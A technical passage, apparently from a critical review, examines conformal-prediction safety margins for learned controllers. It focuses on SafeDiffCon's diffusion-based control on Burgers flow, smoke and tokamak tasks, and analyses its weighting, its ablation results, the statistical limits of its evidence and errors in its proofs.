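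Weighting also works here, because the likelihood ratio has an exact formula. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution function of the predicted score among random candidates in the given situation. The lowest of $N$ independent candidates has the weight

$$\omega(c)=N\left(1-F(s(\hat u))\right)^{N-1},$$

since the other $N-1$ candidates must all have higher scores. With 20 candidates, the weight is close to 20 for the lowest predictions and almost zero for a typical one. The engineer can estimate $F$ by sampling many plans without executing them. The effective sample size falls to $(2N-1)/N^2$ of the calibration set, so 1,000 plans are worth about 98 with 20 candidates and only 20 with 100 candidates. The formula does not cover guidance, which changes the candidates themselves.

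Calibration on complete runs of the optimised controller, the remedy described earlier, needs only one execution per case and no likelihood ratio. The margin covers only the plans that the controller chooses. If the controller in the example picked its plan without regard to the predicted score, the margin would fall from 0.14 back to 0.082. But someone has to execute optimised plans before a margin can be calculated for them, so the method suits a simulator better than a tokamak.

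Any tuning based on the calibration results reintroduces the selection problem. *Conformal Policy Control* notes that methods which optimise a system for its conformal results typically need three separate data sets, one each for training, tuning and final calibration.

### Limiting how far a new policy can depart

*Conformal Policy Control*, published in March 2026, uses data from a policy $\pi_0$ that is already safe enough to decide how much of an optimised policy $\pi_1$ the agent may adopt, without running $\pi_1$ during calibration. The loss is the actual outcome, for example 1 if the action breaks the safety limit and 0 if not, so the method needs no predicted safety score.

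The new policy never makes an action much more likely than the safe policy does. For a bound $\beta$, the limited policy is

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\propto\min\left\{\pi_1(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\right\}.$$

A small $\beta$ reproduces the safe policy, and a large $\beta$ reproduces the optimised policy. In a hypothetical example, a controller can act gently, moderately or strongly. The strong action breaks the limit 40% of the time, and the other two never break it.

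| Action | Safe policy | Optimised policy | Limited policy, $\beta=1.33$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 60% | 10% | 19% |
| Moderate | 30% | 30% | 56% |
| Strong | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| Share of actions that break the limit | 4% | 24% | 10% |

To sample from the limited policy, the controller draws an action from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability $\min\{1,\beta\pi_0/\pi_1\}$. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the example, it always accepts the gentle and moderate actions but accepts the strong one 22% of the time.

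The true failure rate of the strong action is unknown in practice, so the method estimates the risk from the safe policy's data. Each recorded loss $L_i$ receives the normalised weight $\tilde\omega_i$, which is larger if the limited policy makes the recorded action more likely. The largest possible loss, $B$, stands in for the next case and receives the largest weight that case could have. The bound $\beta$ is acceptable if

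$$B\,\tilde\omega_{\max}+\sum_i\tilde\omega_i L_i\le\alpha .$$

Suppose the safe policy took 1,000 actions, 100 of them strong, and 40 of the strong ones broke the limit. For a budget of 10%, the rule sets $\beta$ to about 1.29. Without the allowance for the next case, it would be 1.33.

The method starts near the safe policy, raises $\beta$ step by step, and stops just before the first value that fails, so it cannot skip a failing value to reach a larger one that passes by chance. If the agent tested every $\beta$ and took the largest one with an acceptable estimate, it would favour estimates that were too low by chance, the same selection effect that makes plans look safe.

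The theorem states that the expected loss of the resulting policy is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ would change, in relative terms, if one case in the data were swapped for another. With $\alpha=0.1$, $B=1$ and an average change of 1%, the bound is 10.9%. It applies to the actions that the agent executes, which is the failure rate an operator usually wants to know.

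The paper also gives a guarantee for cases where a larger margin sometimes increases the loss. This guarantee exceeds $\alpha$ by $K\epsilon$, where $K$ limits how fast the loss can change with the margin and $\epsilon$ is the average change in the margin itself. A loss that jumps from 0 to 1 when a plan breaks the limit has no finite $K$, so the guarantee gives no useful bound for false-safe plans. Moving the adjustable setting from the loss to the policy avoids this problem, because the policy changes smoothly with $\beta$ even if the outcomes do not.

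The guarantee depends on three strong assumptions: the initial policy's true risk is already within $\alpha$, each policy gives some probability to every action the others can take, and the situations keep coming from the same distribution. In the smoke task, more than half of the recordings break the limit, so a policy that imitated them could not serve as the safe initial policy at any strict risk level. Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only on average over situations and calibration data.

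The method also requires the probability that each policy gives to an action. A language model outputs this probability directly, but a diffusion controller requires a long calculation or an estimate, and the paper notes that errors in estimated ratios invalidate conformal guarantees. Even when the probabilities are known, calculating the exact weights over several rounds takes too much computation. The experiments treat the earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, so they test an approximation of the exact procedure that the theorem covers.

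None of the experiments controlled a physical system. In one, a learner chose which records to measure from three data sets, including one on the motion of a robot arm. The method kept the share of forbidden choices at the target of 20% while the prediction error fell. In another, a small language model proposed sequences of symbols in a synthetic test modelled on protein design. Without the limit, the share of infeasible sequences soon exceeded 80%. With a lax limit ($\alpha$ above 0.6), the share stayed within the target and the search found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer trials. In a two-dimensional optimisation task with a target of 40%, the method stayed below the target at all three settings of the search, while the same search without the method exceeded it. These targets are far above what an operator of a furnace or a vehicle would accept. A stricter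 target would leave less room to depart from the safe policy, and justifying any departure would take much more data.

### Widening the margin when the surroundings change

A margin can also fail because the surroundings change while the controller stays the same. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies a vehicle that plans around other road users whose behaviour varies with conditions such as traffic density. The error is the distance between another road user's actual position and the position the vehicle's model predicted. As long as the other road users do not react to the vehicle, this error does not depend on the vehicle's plan, so one margin around their predicted paths covers every plan the vehicle might select.

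Their method has four steps.

1. Before deployment, a diffusion model learns how the prediction errors vary with an observable quantity, such as traffic density.
2. During operation, the vehicle measures that quantity, and the diffusion model generates several hundred artificial errors for the current conditions.
3. The vehicle computes a conformal margin from these errors and widens it to allow for the difference between generated and real ones.
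4. A planner chooses a short plan that stays clear of the widened regions, executes its first action and plans again.

The diffusion model supplies the calibration data rather than the plans. To cover the whole run, the method scales each error by its usual size, then takes the largest across all time steps, prediction distances and road users.

The widening uses a bound on the shift. Suppose that a real error can exceed its generated counterpart by at most $\Delta$, except in a share $\rho$ of cases where it can be any size. Then, for any $q$,

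$$P(R>q+\Delta)\le P(R_{\text{gen}}>q)+\rho,$$

where $R$ is the real error and $R_{\text{gen}}$ the generated one. The controller can therefore spend $\rho$ of its accepted failure rate on the exceptional cases, and its margin becomes

$$q_{\text{robust}}=Q_{1-\alpha+\rho}+\Delta,$$

where $Q$ is the quantile of the generated errors, with a small correction for their finite number. With 1,000 generated errors, $\alpha=0.1$, $\rho=0.02$ and $\Delta=0.01$, the margin is the 922nd smallest error plus 0.01, instead of the 901st smallest. If $\rho$ exceeds about 0.098, no finite margin is enough.

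If the shift bound is correct and the planner finds a permissible plan at every step, the vehicle avoids all collisions with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Neither condition is guaranteed, and a wider margin makes a permissible plan harder to find. The theorem does not cover the case where no such plan exists.

The shift bound is harder to establish because it requires some information about the new conditions. Rahaman and colleagues estimate it from a few recordings made under those conditions, or under the nearest conditions for which recordings exist. They also derive a bound from the diffusion model's denoising error on held-out data. That bound limits an average discrepancy (the 2-Wasserstein distance), which can be small even when a few errors differ a lot, so it does not by itself bound the largest difference $\Delta$. The guarantee assumes the shift bound is correct and does not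 account for the risk that it was set too low.

The method was tested in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, under ten versions of the obstacles' speeds and goals. The diffusion model had trained on only five of these. When the vehicle followed a single plan for the whole run, it often broke the safety constraint with a margin from the original conditions. A margin based on generated errors without the extra widening also led to violations. The widened margin kept safety near 100% and coverage at the 90% target in all ten versions, with either way of computing the bound. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where the narrower margins failed to cover the obstacles' paths, so the collision rate alone would not have revealed many of the margin failures.

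Planning took about 42 milliseconds per step without generated errors and less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 of them. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use. But the simulation advances in steps of an eighth of a second, so a controller that takes up to half a second to plan each step might not keep up.

They leave the case where other road users respond to the vehicle for future work. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses it by updating the policy in rounds. After round $j$, the vehicle has a margin $q_j$ that is valid for the current policy. The margin for planning the next policy is

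$$r_{j+1}=q_j+M_{j+1},$$

where $M_{j+1}$ bounds how much the errors can grow because the others respond to the policy change. If the current margin is 0.5 metres and the change can add at most 0.2, the next policy must keep 0.7 metres clear. A smaller policy change needs a smaller addition, but to calculate it, the designer needs a bound on how strongly people react to a vehicle that has just changed its behaviour.

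## How SafeDiffCon builds a margin into a diffusion controller

Hu and colleagues build SafeDiffCon's safety margin into the training loss, so that the model learns to generate plans with room for error. They do this because a check on finished plans can only reject them, and it would reject most plans from a model trained on mostly unsafe recordings.

The algorithm starts by pre-training a diffusion model on recorded states and controls. Post-training then shifts the model towards plans that are safer and more effective in general. When the controller receives a particular target, a final fine-tuning stage adapts the model to that task. The algorithm measures the model's errors again in every round of post-training and fine-tuning, so the margin changes.

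### Pre-training and the calibration set

Before any training, Hu and colleagues set aside some of the recorded trajectories as a calibration set. For the Burgers equation, they keep 1,000 trajectories for calibration and train on the other 39,000. About 90% of the trajectories in each set break the safety limit.

Pre-training uses the ordinary denoising loss on pairs of states and controls. In the Burgers task, the network receives the initial and target states as fixed inputs and generates the flow and forces in between. It also generates the safety score. In the smoke task, the score is a single number, so copies of it fill a channel next to the smoke and velocity maps.

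### Measuring the model's error

For each calibration example, the recording contains both the controls $w_i$ and the states $u_i$ that followed. The model samples its predicted states $\hat u_i$ with the clean controls held fixed during denoising, and the error is

$$\Delta_i=|s(\hat u_i)-s(u_i)|.$$

If the recorded flow scores 0.70 and the model predicts 0.66, the error is 0.04.

The paper describes clean controls with noisy states as a special case of the network's training inputs. This seems overstated, since the training loss adds the same level of noise to both. The network may therefore predict less accurately on these inputs than on its usual ones, and $\Delta_i$ includes that extra error. The controller generates its own plans differently, starting with both states and controls as noise, so $\Delta_i$ only approximates the error in those plans.

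### The uncertainty quantile

The calibration examples are recordings, but the controller will execute plans of its own. SafeDiffCon corrects for the difference with the likelihood ratios of weighted conformal prediction. The adapted model should generate plans with a density proportional to $p_\theta e^{-W}$, where $p_\theta$ is the density that the pre-trained model has learned and $W$ is a penalty for danger and poor performance. Dividing by the density $p$ of the recordings gives

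$$\omega_i\propto\frac{p_\theta(u_i,w_i)}{p(u_i,w_i)}\,e^{-W(u_i,w_i)}\approx e^{-W(u_i,w_i)}.$$

The last step assumes that pre-training brought $p_\theta$ close enough to $p$ for the two to cancel. Theorem 4.3 of the paper concerns this approximation. It avoids having to compute the density of a diffusion model or train a classifier to estimate the ratio. But the weights then describe the target distribution of training, which may differ from the distribution the model actually learns.

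Next, the algorithm sorts the errors and divides each error's weight by the total weight. The margin $Q$, which the paper calls the uncertainty quantile, is the smallest error at which the running sum of these normalized weights reaches $(1-\alpha)(1+1/n)$. With 1,000 equal weights and $\alpha=0.05$, that is the 951st smallest error, the same as in ordinary conformal prediction. Standard weighted conformal prediction also uses the new plan's own weight, so its margin varies from plan to plan. SafeDiffCon uses the same $Q$ for all plans, so $Q$ is easy to include as a constant in a training loss.

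The paper's own formula for this step instead multiplies each error by its normalised weight and takes a quantile of the products. With 1,000 equal weights, this would make every error a thousand times smaller. But the paper's Theorem 4.3 uses the weights as probabilities, as weighted conformal prediction does, and the examples below follow the theorem.

### The penalty

Everything after pre-training revolves around the penalty

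$$W(u,w)=\max\left(s(u)+Q-s_0,\ 0\right)+\gamma J(u,w).$$

The first term is zero as long as the score plus the margin stays within the limit, and above that it rises one for one with the score. The weight of the objective is $\gamma$, which is 0.01 in the main results. In the smoke task, $J$ is minus the share of smoke delivered, so delivering all the smoke instead of none lowers $W$ by only 0.01. Once the first term is above zero, one more percentage point of smoke in the forbidden region raises $W$ by the same amount. Among plans that stay within the limit by at least $Q$, $W$ depends only on the objective.

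### Post-training with weighted examples

Post-training continues on the same recordings but multiplies each example's loss by $e^{-W}$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{post}}=\mathbb E_{(u,w)\sim p,\;k,\;\epsilon}\left[e^{-W(u,w)}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_k,k)\|^2\right],$$

where $z_k$ is the pair $[u,w]$ with noise of level $k$ added. An example with a weight of 0.5 has half the influence of one with a weight of 1, as if it appeared in the data half as often.

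Theorem 4.2 states that a model trained this way generates plans from the distribution

$$p^*(u,w)=\frac{p(u,w)\,e^{-W(u,w)}}{Z},$$

with $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Write $\ell_\theta(u,w)$ for the denoising error on one example, averaged over noise. Then

$$\int p\,e^{-W}\,\ell_\theta\;du\,dw=Z\int p^*\,\ell_\theta\;du\,dw.$$

The left side is the weighted loss on the recordings. The right side is $Z$ times the ordinary loss on data from $p^*$. Since $Z$ does not depend on the network's parameters $\theta$, the same parameters minimise both losses. A diffusion model that minimises the ordinary loss on data from $p^*$ reproduces $p^*$.

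*Fenchel Tilting* (2026), on fine-tuning generative models in general, uses the same identity and derives what the network learns at a given noisy input $y$. The best prediction of the noise becomes a weighted average,

$$\frac{\mathbb E[e^{-W}\epsilon\mid y]}{\mathbb E[e^{-W}\mid y]}.$$

Suppose a noisy plan could equally well have come from a safe recording with a weight of 1 or an unsafe one with a weight of 0.2. Before post-training, both recordings have equal influence on the network's prediction. Afterwards, the safe recording has five sixths of the influence, so denoising moves the plan mostly toward it.

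One reason to prefer the exponential to other decreasing functions is that $p^*$ minimises $\mathbb E_r[W]+D_{KL}(r\,\|\,p)$ over all distributions $r$. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $r$ departs from the recordings. Post-training therefore lowers the penalty without moving further than necessary from the data where the model's predictions are most reliable.

The theorem assumes that the network minimises the loss exactly. Even then, $e^{-W}$ is never zero, so post-training makes unsafe plans rarer but does not eliminate them. Post-training also cannot introduce plans that are missing from the recordings.

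In systems with real randomness, the weighting can also make the model underestimate risk, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose one control sequence leads to a safe outcome half the time and to an unsafe outcome with $W=2$ the other half. The unsafe recordings have a weight of $e^{-2}\approx0.135$, so after post-training the model predicts the unsafe outcome for these controls in only 12% of samples. The Burgers equation has no randomness, so this distortion can't arise there.

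### What a larger margin does to the weights

The following weights are for three invented Burgers recordings, with a limit of 0.64 and the objective left out.

| Recorded safety score | Weight with $Q=0.03$ | Weight with $Q=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The recording with a score of 0.60 is safe, at 0.04 below the limit. A margin of 0.03 raises its score to 0.63, which is still below the limit, so its weight does not change. A margin of 0.10 raises the score to 0.70, which is 0.06 over the limit, and the weight falls to $e^{-0.06}\approx0.94$.

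That correction is very mild. Only about 10% of the Burgers recordings are safe. For them to make up 90% of the weighted data, the unsafe ones would need an average weight of about 0.013, or a penalty of roughly 4.4 each, on a scale where the limit is 0.64. So either post-training accounts for only part of the safety improvement, or the safety term needs a large multiplier. The formula for $W$ has no such multiplier, but the paper's settings for the smoke task list a weight of 10,000 on the safety term in the guidance. With a multiplier of only 100 in the loss, the weight of the borderline recording would drop from 1 to 0.0025 as $Q$ rose from 0.03 to 0.10.

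The margin used in post-training is for the plans that the model will generate later. The recordings themselves don't need one, because $s(u)$ is their actual score and has no prediction error. A model trained to target scores just below 0.64 would produce many false-safe plans if its errors were often as large as 0.10, and a check with a margin of 0.10 would reject nearly all its plans. Training the model to target scores below 0.54 leads it to produce plans that can pass such a check.

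The published algorithm returns the last controls it samples without checking whether their predicted score plus $Q$ is within the limit. An operator could add this check without collecting new data.

### Fine-tuning on the task at hand

Post-training happens once, for all tasks. When a specific target arrives, Hu and colleagues repeat three steps.

1. Measure the current model's errors on the calibration set and compute $Q$.
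2. Sample plans for the target, with $W$ as the guidance.
3. Adjust the network's parameters by a gradient step that lowers the total $W$ of the sampled plans.

After the last round, the controller samples once more with guidance and returns the controls. This sample uses a $Q$ from before the last gradient step, so the margin was calculated for a slightly earlier version of the model.

In the guidance, $Q$ is a constant with no gradient, so it changes where the safety term stops pushing a plan but not the direction of the push. For a Burgers plan, the push stops at a predicted score of 0.61 with $Q=0.03$ and at 0.54 with $Q=0.10$.

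Guidance changes one plan and leaves the network as it was. Fine-tuning changes the network, by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{fine}}=\sum W(\hat u,w)$$

over the plans just sampled. Unlike post-training, this loss uses the model's predicted states, and the same parameters produce those states and the controls. The loss can therefore fall because the model proposes safer controls, or because it predicts safer states for controls that are as dangerous as before. Only the former helps the real system.

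Recomputing $Q$ in every round partly protects against fine-tuning that makes the model overestimate safety. If the model overestimates the safety of controls in general, its errors on the calibration set grow, and so does the margin. But if it does so only for the new plans, and not for the recorded control sequences, $Q$ doesn't change.

### Gradients through the last denoising step only

A sampled plan is the result of a long chain of computations (100 denoising steps in the Burgers and smoke tasks), and every step uses the same parameters $\theta$. If $z_1$ is the plan before the last step and $z_0$ the finished plan, the exact derivative is

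$$\frac{dz_0}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_1}\,\frac{dz_1}{d\theta}.$$

The second term contains the same expression one step earlier, and so on back to the initial noise. Computing it requires storing the network's intermediate values for all the steps. Hu and colleagues consider the memory use unmanageable, so they keep only the first term.

*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) estimates that training an image generator this way would take about 1 terabyte of graphics memory, against 20 gigabytes for ordinary training. The paper's method stores only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the others when it needs them, which cut memory use from 512 to 15 gigabytes but requires more computation.

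The shortcut's effect on quality is less clear. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) found that dropping the early steps made training image generators faster and better, and reports the best trade-off with a single step. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) found the opposite tendency in video generators. The overall score rose from 53.16 with one step to 54.36 with two and 55.38 with four, while peak memory grew from 56 to 75 gigabytes. The paper also notes that the shortened gradient is biased, meaning it differs from the full gradient even on average.

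For a controller, the bias plausibly means that the shortened gradient misses how the network's parameters affect the plan's broad shape, since the early denoising steps settle that shape and the last one only cleans it up. Guidance and changes to the shared parameters reduce this problem because both affect every step, including the early ones. Hu and colleagues don't compare different numbers of steps, so it's unclear whether a longer chain would help in their tasks.

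### Why the method needs no experiments

None of these stages executes a plan. The errors come from recorded pairs of controls and outcomes, the weights come from a formula, and the fine-tuning loss comes from the model's own predictions. The simulator only evaluates the finished controls.

SafeDiffCon avoids experiments, so it has to infer the errors of its new plans from old recordings. It recomputes $Q$ in every round from the same 1,000 Burgers trajectories, so it gains no new evidence about the real system even though the network changes between rounds. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, by contrast, has a vehicle execute each new policy many times and measures the errors that the policy causes.

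### A margin that depends on itself

The definition of $Q$ is circular. $Q$ is a quantile of weighted errors, the weights are $e^{-W}$, and $W$ contains $Q$. A consistent margin would have to satisfy

$$Q=\text{Quantile}\left(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n;\ \text{weights } e^{-W_Q(u_i,w_i)}\right),$$

where $W_Q$ is the penalty computed with that same $Q$. The algorithm has a natural way to deal with this, which is to compute the weights from the previous round's $Q$ and then take the new quantile. In the first round there is no previous $Q$, and the paper gives no starting value. Zero would work, and so would equal weights for all the examples.

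Repeating the calculation does not always lead to a consistent value, as a small invented case shows. The case has $\alpha=0.1$, a limit of 0.64 and 1,000 calibration examples. It ignores the objective and keeps the network fixed. Of the examples, 896 have a score of 0.40 and an error of 0.02, and 104 have a score of 0.60 and an error of 0.10. The quantile must cover 90.09% of the weight.

With $Q=0.02$, no example has a penalty and all the weights are equal. The small errors then have 89.6% of the weight, which is too little, so the new $Q$ is 0.10. With $Q=0.10$, the 104 borderline examples have a weight of 0.94 each. The small errors now have 90.15% of the weight, which is enough, so $Q$ returns to 0.02. $Q$ alternates between these two values forever, and no consistent $Q$ exists.

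Real errors take many different values, so the jumps would usually be smaller. $Q$ also can't grow without limit, because it never exceeds the largest calibration error as long as the required share is below 100%. Once $Q$ is so large that every calibration example is over the limit, raising it further multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the normalised weights stay the same. A large multiplier on the safety term would make the loop more sensitive, because small changes in $Q$ would then change the weights a lot.

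Two other papers address a similar problem, in which the margin and the policy depend on each other, and both start from an explicit margin. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* starts with one large enough to be safe, such as 2 metres around a pedestrian's predicted path, and derives conditions under which the margins and policies converge. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which covers controllers with barrier functions, doesn't require the starting margin to be safe. Hu and colleagues don't prove a convergence condition for $Q$, but an engineer who uses SafeDiffCon can record $Q$ in every round and see whether it settles.

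## What SafeDiffCon's experiments and proofs establish

SafeDiffCon kept every test trajectory within the safety limit in three simulated tasks. Without the margin, some trajectories exceeded the limit in each task. This is good evidence that the margin helps, but not that it is large enough with the stated probability. That claim rests on a theorem whose published proof has several gaps.

### Results on the three tasks

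In the Burgers task, the controller must bring the flow to a target state. In the smoke task, the controller can push the fluid only around the edge of the area. The smoke starts on the left, and its best route to the target is likely to pass through the forbidden region. In the tokamak task, the controller must keep two plasma quantities (one related to pressure, the other to how the current is distributed) close to changing targets while $q_{95}$ stays above its limit.

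The safety limits are 0.64 for the highest squared flow, 0.1 for the share of smoke in the forbidden region and −4.98 for minus the lowest $q_{95}$. In the training data, 89.7% of the Burgers recordings, 53.1% of the smoke recordings and 71.18% of the tokamak recordings break these limits.

Hu and colleagues compared SafeDiffCon with seven other controllers. BC imitates the recorded controls, and BC-Safe imitates only the safe recordings. PID, a standard industrial method, reacts to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. SL-Lag improves the controls by gradient descent through a learned simulator, with a penalty that grows while the plan breaks the limit. MPC-Lag does the same but replans at every step. The other two are TREBI and the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT).

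In the table, "error" is the distance from the target, so lower is better, and "unsafe" is the share of test trajectories that broke the limit at any point.

| Method | Burgers error | Burgers unsafe | Smoke delivered | Smoke unsafe | Tokamak error | Tokamak unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.0001 | 38% | 71% | 88% | 0.0610 | 42% |
| BC-Safe | 0.0002 | 14% | 25% | 8% | 0.0811 | 4% |
| PID | 0.0968 | 0% | – | – | – | – |
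| SL-Lag | 0.0115 | 0% | – | – | 0.8812 | 0% |
| MPC-Lag | 0.0092 | 0% | – | – | 0.8659 | 0% |
| CDT | 0.0012 | 16% | 70% | 30% | 0.0071 | 8% |
| TREBI | 0.0074 | 0% | 70% | 18% | 0.0261 | 0% |
| SafeDiffCon | 0.0011 | 0% | 35% | 0% | 0.0094 | 0% |

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues call SafeDiffCon "the only method that satisfies all safety constraints". They state more precisely in their slides that each baseline failed on at least one task. Four baselines had no violations on Burgers, and three had none on the tokamak. SafeDiffCon's advantage over these baselines is performance. TREBI had the lowest error among them on both tasks, and SafeDiffCon's error was about a seventh of TREBI's on Burgers and about a third on the tokamak. Hu and colleagues also claim in the slides that SafeDiffCon has the best control performance among all methods, which is true only if one leaves out the methods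 that broke the safety limit.

So the claim that SafeDiffCon is the only safe method depends on the smoke task, where SL-Lag and MPC-Lag failed to achieve reasonable control and PID has no result. TREBI is the important comparison because it failed only on this task. On the other tasks it could replan during a run, which Hu and colleagues consider an unfair advantage over SafeDiffCon. On the smoke task they let it plan only once, because repeated planning took too much computation. It also used 20 denoising steps to SafeDiffCon's 100, and its listed guidance strengths were 5,000 for the reward and 0.01 for safety. SafeDiffCon's settings give the safety term a weight of 10,000, though the two programs may scale these numbers differently. TREBI's 18% is therefore weak evidence of what it would achieve with replanning and stronger safety guidance.

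SafeDiffCon was also faster than TREBI. Hu and colleagues report inference times on Burgers of 2.4 minutes for SafeDiffCon, 13.6 for TREBI and 26.3 for MPC-Lag. CDT and the simple methods took less than a minute.

### What happens without the margin

Hu and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them one at a time. Each cell gives the share of unsafe trajectories, followed by the error or the smoke delivered.

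| Version | Burgers | Smoke | Tokamak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0%, 0.0011 | 0%, 35% | 0%, 0.0094 |
| No margin ($Q=0$) | 30%, 0.0006 | 12%, 64% | 28%, 0.0269 |
| No post-training | 4%, 0.0014 | 12%, 49% | 10%, 0.0153 |
| No fine-tuning | 40%, 0.0007 | 8%, 47% | 50%, 0.0210 |

Most of these differences are too large to be due to luck in the choice of test cases. Even on the smoke task, where the margin had the smallest effect, 6 failures out of 50 against none would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The evidence for post-training on Burgers is much weaker, since 2 failures against none would arise by chance about half the time. The published row for that version also contains an error. It lists 4% of trajectories but 50% of time steps as unsafe, and the second figure cannot exceed the first. The chance calculations all ignore variation between training runs, for which the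 tables give no figures.

Adding the margin reduced performance on Burgers and smoke, as expected. The smoke delivered fell from 64% to 35%. On the tokamak, adding the margin cut the error to about a third of what it was without it. A tighter limit alone should not reduce the error, so part of that difference may come from variation between runs.

The smoke failures without the margin were severe. The average excess over the limit was 0.0623. If this average covers all test cases, the 12% that failed exceeded the limit by about 0.52 on average, so about 62% of the smoke entered the forbidden region instead of the permitted 10%. A margin of 0.02 or 0.05 would not have covered gaps of that size. A margin above 0.1 would have exceeded the limit, and since the score cannot be negative, no plan could then keep its whole interval within the safe range. The penalty would push every plan towards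 zero smoke in the region. The tables do not give the values of $Q$, so it is unclear whether the margin acted as an error bound or as extra pressure towards caution.

Hu and colleagues attribute the failures without $Q$ to inaccurate safety predictions. This is plausible, but the tables contain only actual scores, so they can't confirm it. Because guidance is a soft penalty, some of the failed plans may also have had predicted scores above the limit. In that case, the controller executed plans that the model had predicted to be unsafe, and checking the predicted scores before execution would have stopped them.

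The ablation also compares the conformal margin with no margin. It does not include a fixed margin, such as a Burgers limit of 0.60 instead of 0.64, which an engineer might try first. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from measuring the model's errors and how much comes from having any margin.

### How much a count of zero can show

The Burgers test has 50 cases. If the true failure rate is $r$, the probability of seeing no failure is $(1-r)^{50}$. This falls to 5% at

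$$r = 1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 0.058,$$

so at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 5.8%. Hu and colleagues do not state the number of test cases for the other tasks. Every share of unsafe trajectories they report there is an even percentage, which suggests 50 cases again, and thus the same bound for each.

When Hu and colleagues raised the objective's weight $\gamma$ on the smoke task from 0.01 to 0.1 or 0.3, unsafe trajectories rose from zero to 2%, probably one case in 50, and the smoke delivered rose from 35% to about 50%. Zero and one in 50 are statistically indistinguishable, so the higher settings may be just as safe. If Hu and colleagues chose 0.01 because it gave no violations on these same test cases, the reported zero slightly understates the risk, just as a predicted score does when a plan is chosen because that score is low.

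Two further tables report tokamak results for different coverage levels and different shares of data set aside for calibration. Their column headings don't match their captions. Going by the captions, the smallest calibration share (0.5%) gave 4% unsafe trajectories, and shares of 1% and 2% gave none. There were also no unsafe trajectories at any coverage level between 80% and 95%.

All 50 runs were safe even at 80% coverage, where the margin may be too small in one case in five. If each of those cases had broken the limit, the chance of 50 safe runs would have been about one in 70,000. The plans therefore had protection beyond the nominal coverage, perhaps because many had predicted scores well below the limit or because the margin was larger than necessary. The margin's exact level apparently did not matter on the tokamak, but removing the margin made 28% of the runs unsafe.

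Another weakness of the tokamak result is that the actual scores come from a learned simulator. The simulator predicts the plasma in steps of 100 milliseconds and uses each prediction as input for the next, so its errors can accumulate. Hu and colleagues did not test the plans on the real KSTAR tokamak.

### Nobody measured the coverage

Hu and colleagues do not report how often the actual score fell within the margin $Q$ of the predicted score. The share of safe trajectories does not show this, because trajectories can be safe even when $Q$ is far too small, if the plans are well inside the limit, or when it is far too large, though performance then suffers.

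The measurement would need no new experiments, because the model supplies a predicted score for each test case and the simulator supplies the actual one. It would only require subtracting one from the other and comparing the difference with $Q$. Tibshirani and colleagues made this check for weighted conformal prediction in the aerofoil test described earlier. Fifty cases would give only a rough estimate, but that would be enough to distinguish a margin that covers half of the errors from one that covers 95%.

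Without such a measurement, the coverage claim depends on the paper's central theorem, Theorem 4.1. It relies on results from Tibshirani and colleagues to extend the coverage probability of $1-\alpha$ to new plans whose distribution differs from that of the calibration recordings.

### The printed formula for the margin

The formula in Hu and colleagues' paper multiplies the errors by the normalised weights instead of using the weights as probabilities. In the earlier example, with errors of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.09, a target of 80%, and double weight on the two largest errors, the standard rule gives a margin of 0.09.

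Under the printed rule, the weights add up to 11. The seven smallest errors become 0.0009 to 0.0064, and the two largest become 0.0145 and 0.0164, which makes the margin about 0.015. Only one of the nine original errors falls within it, and that error has about 8% of the probability, so a margin meant to cover 80% of new cases would cover about 8%.

The proofs in the paper's appendix use the standard rule, and the public code would show whether the experiments do too. The ablation suggests that they do, and that the printed rule is a misprint rather than a mistake in the experiments. With 1,000 calibration examples, the printed rule would make $Q$ practically zero, so setting $Q$ to exactly zero should have changed almost nothing, but on Burgers it raised the unsafe share from 0% to 30%. The remaining objections assume the standard rule.

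### Mistakes in the proof that have simple repairs

The theorem requires the recordings' distribution $p$ to be absolutely continuous with respect to the new plans' distribution $\tilde p$, so every kind of case in the recordings must also be possible for the new controller. Tibshirani and colleagues require the reverse, that $\tilde p$ be absolutely continuous with respect to $p$. The theorem's printed condition is probably a slip. It can hold even if the controller uses forces larger than any in the recordings. Both conditions hold for the ideal target distribution, which is proportional to $p\,e^{-W}$, because $e^{-W}$ is never zero.

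The proof also shows separately that the actual score is below the upper end of the interval and above the lower end, each with probability at least $1-\alpha$. It then concludes that both hold together with the same probability, but the separate bounds guarantee only $1-2\alpha$, or 90% when $\alpha$ is 5%. The two-sided result at $1-\alpha$ still follows directly from the theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues, because $Q$ is a quantile of absolute errors. The error also doesn't matter for safety, which depends only on the upper end.

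Another difference from the standard method is that SafeDiffCon ignores the weight of the new plan. The standard rule takes the smallest error at which the summed calibration weights reach

$$(1-\alpha)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i+\omega_{n+1}\right).$$

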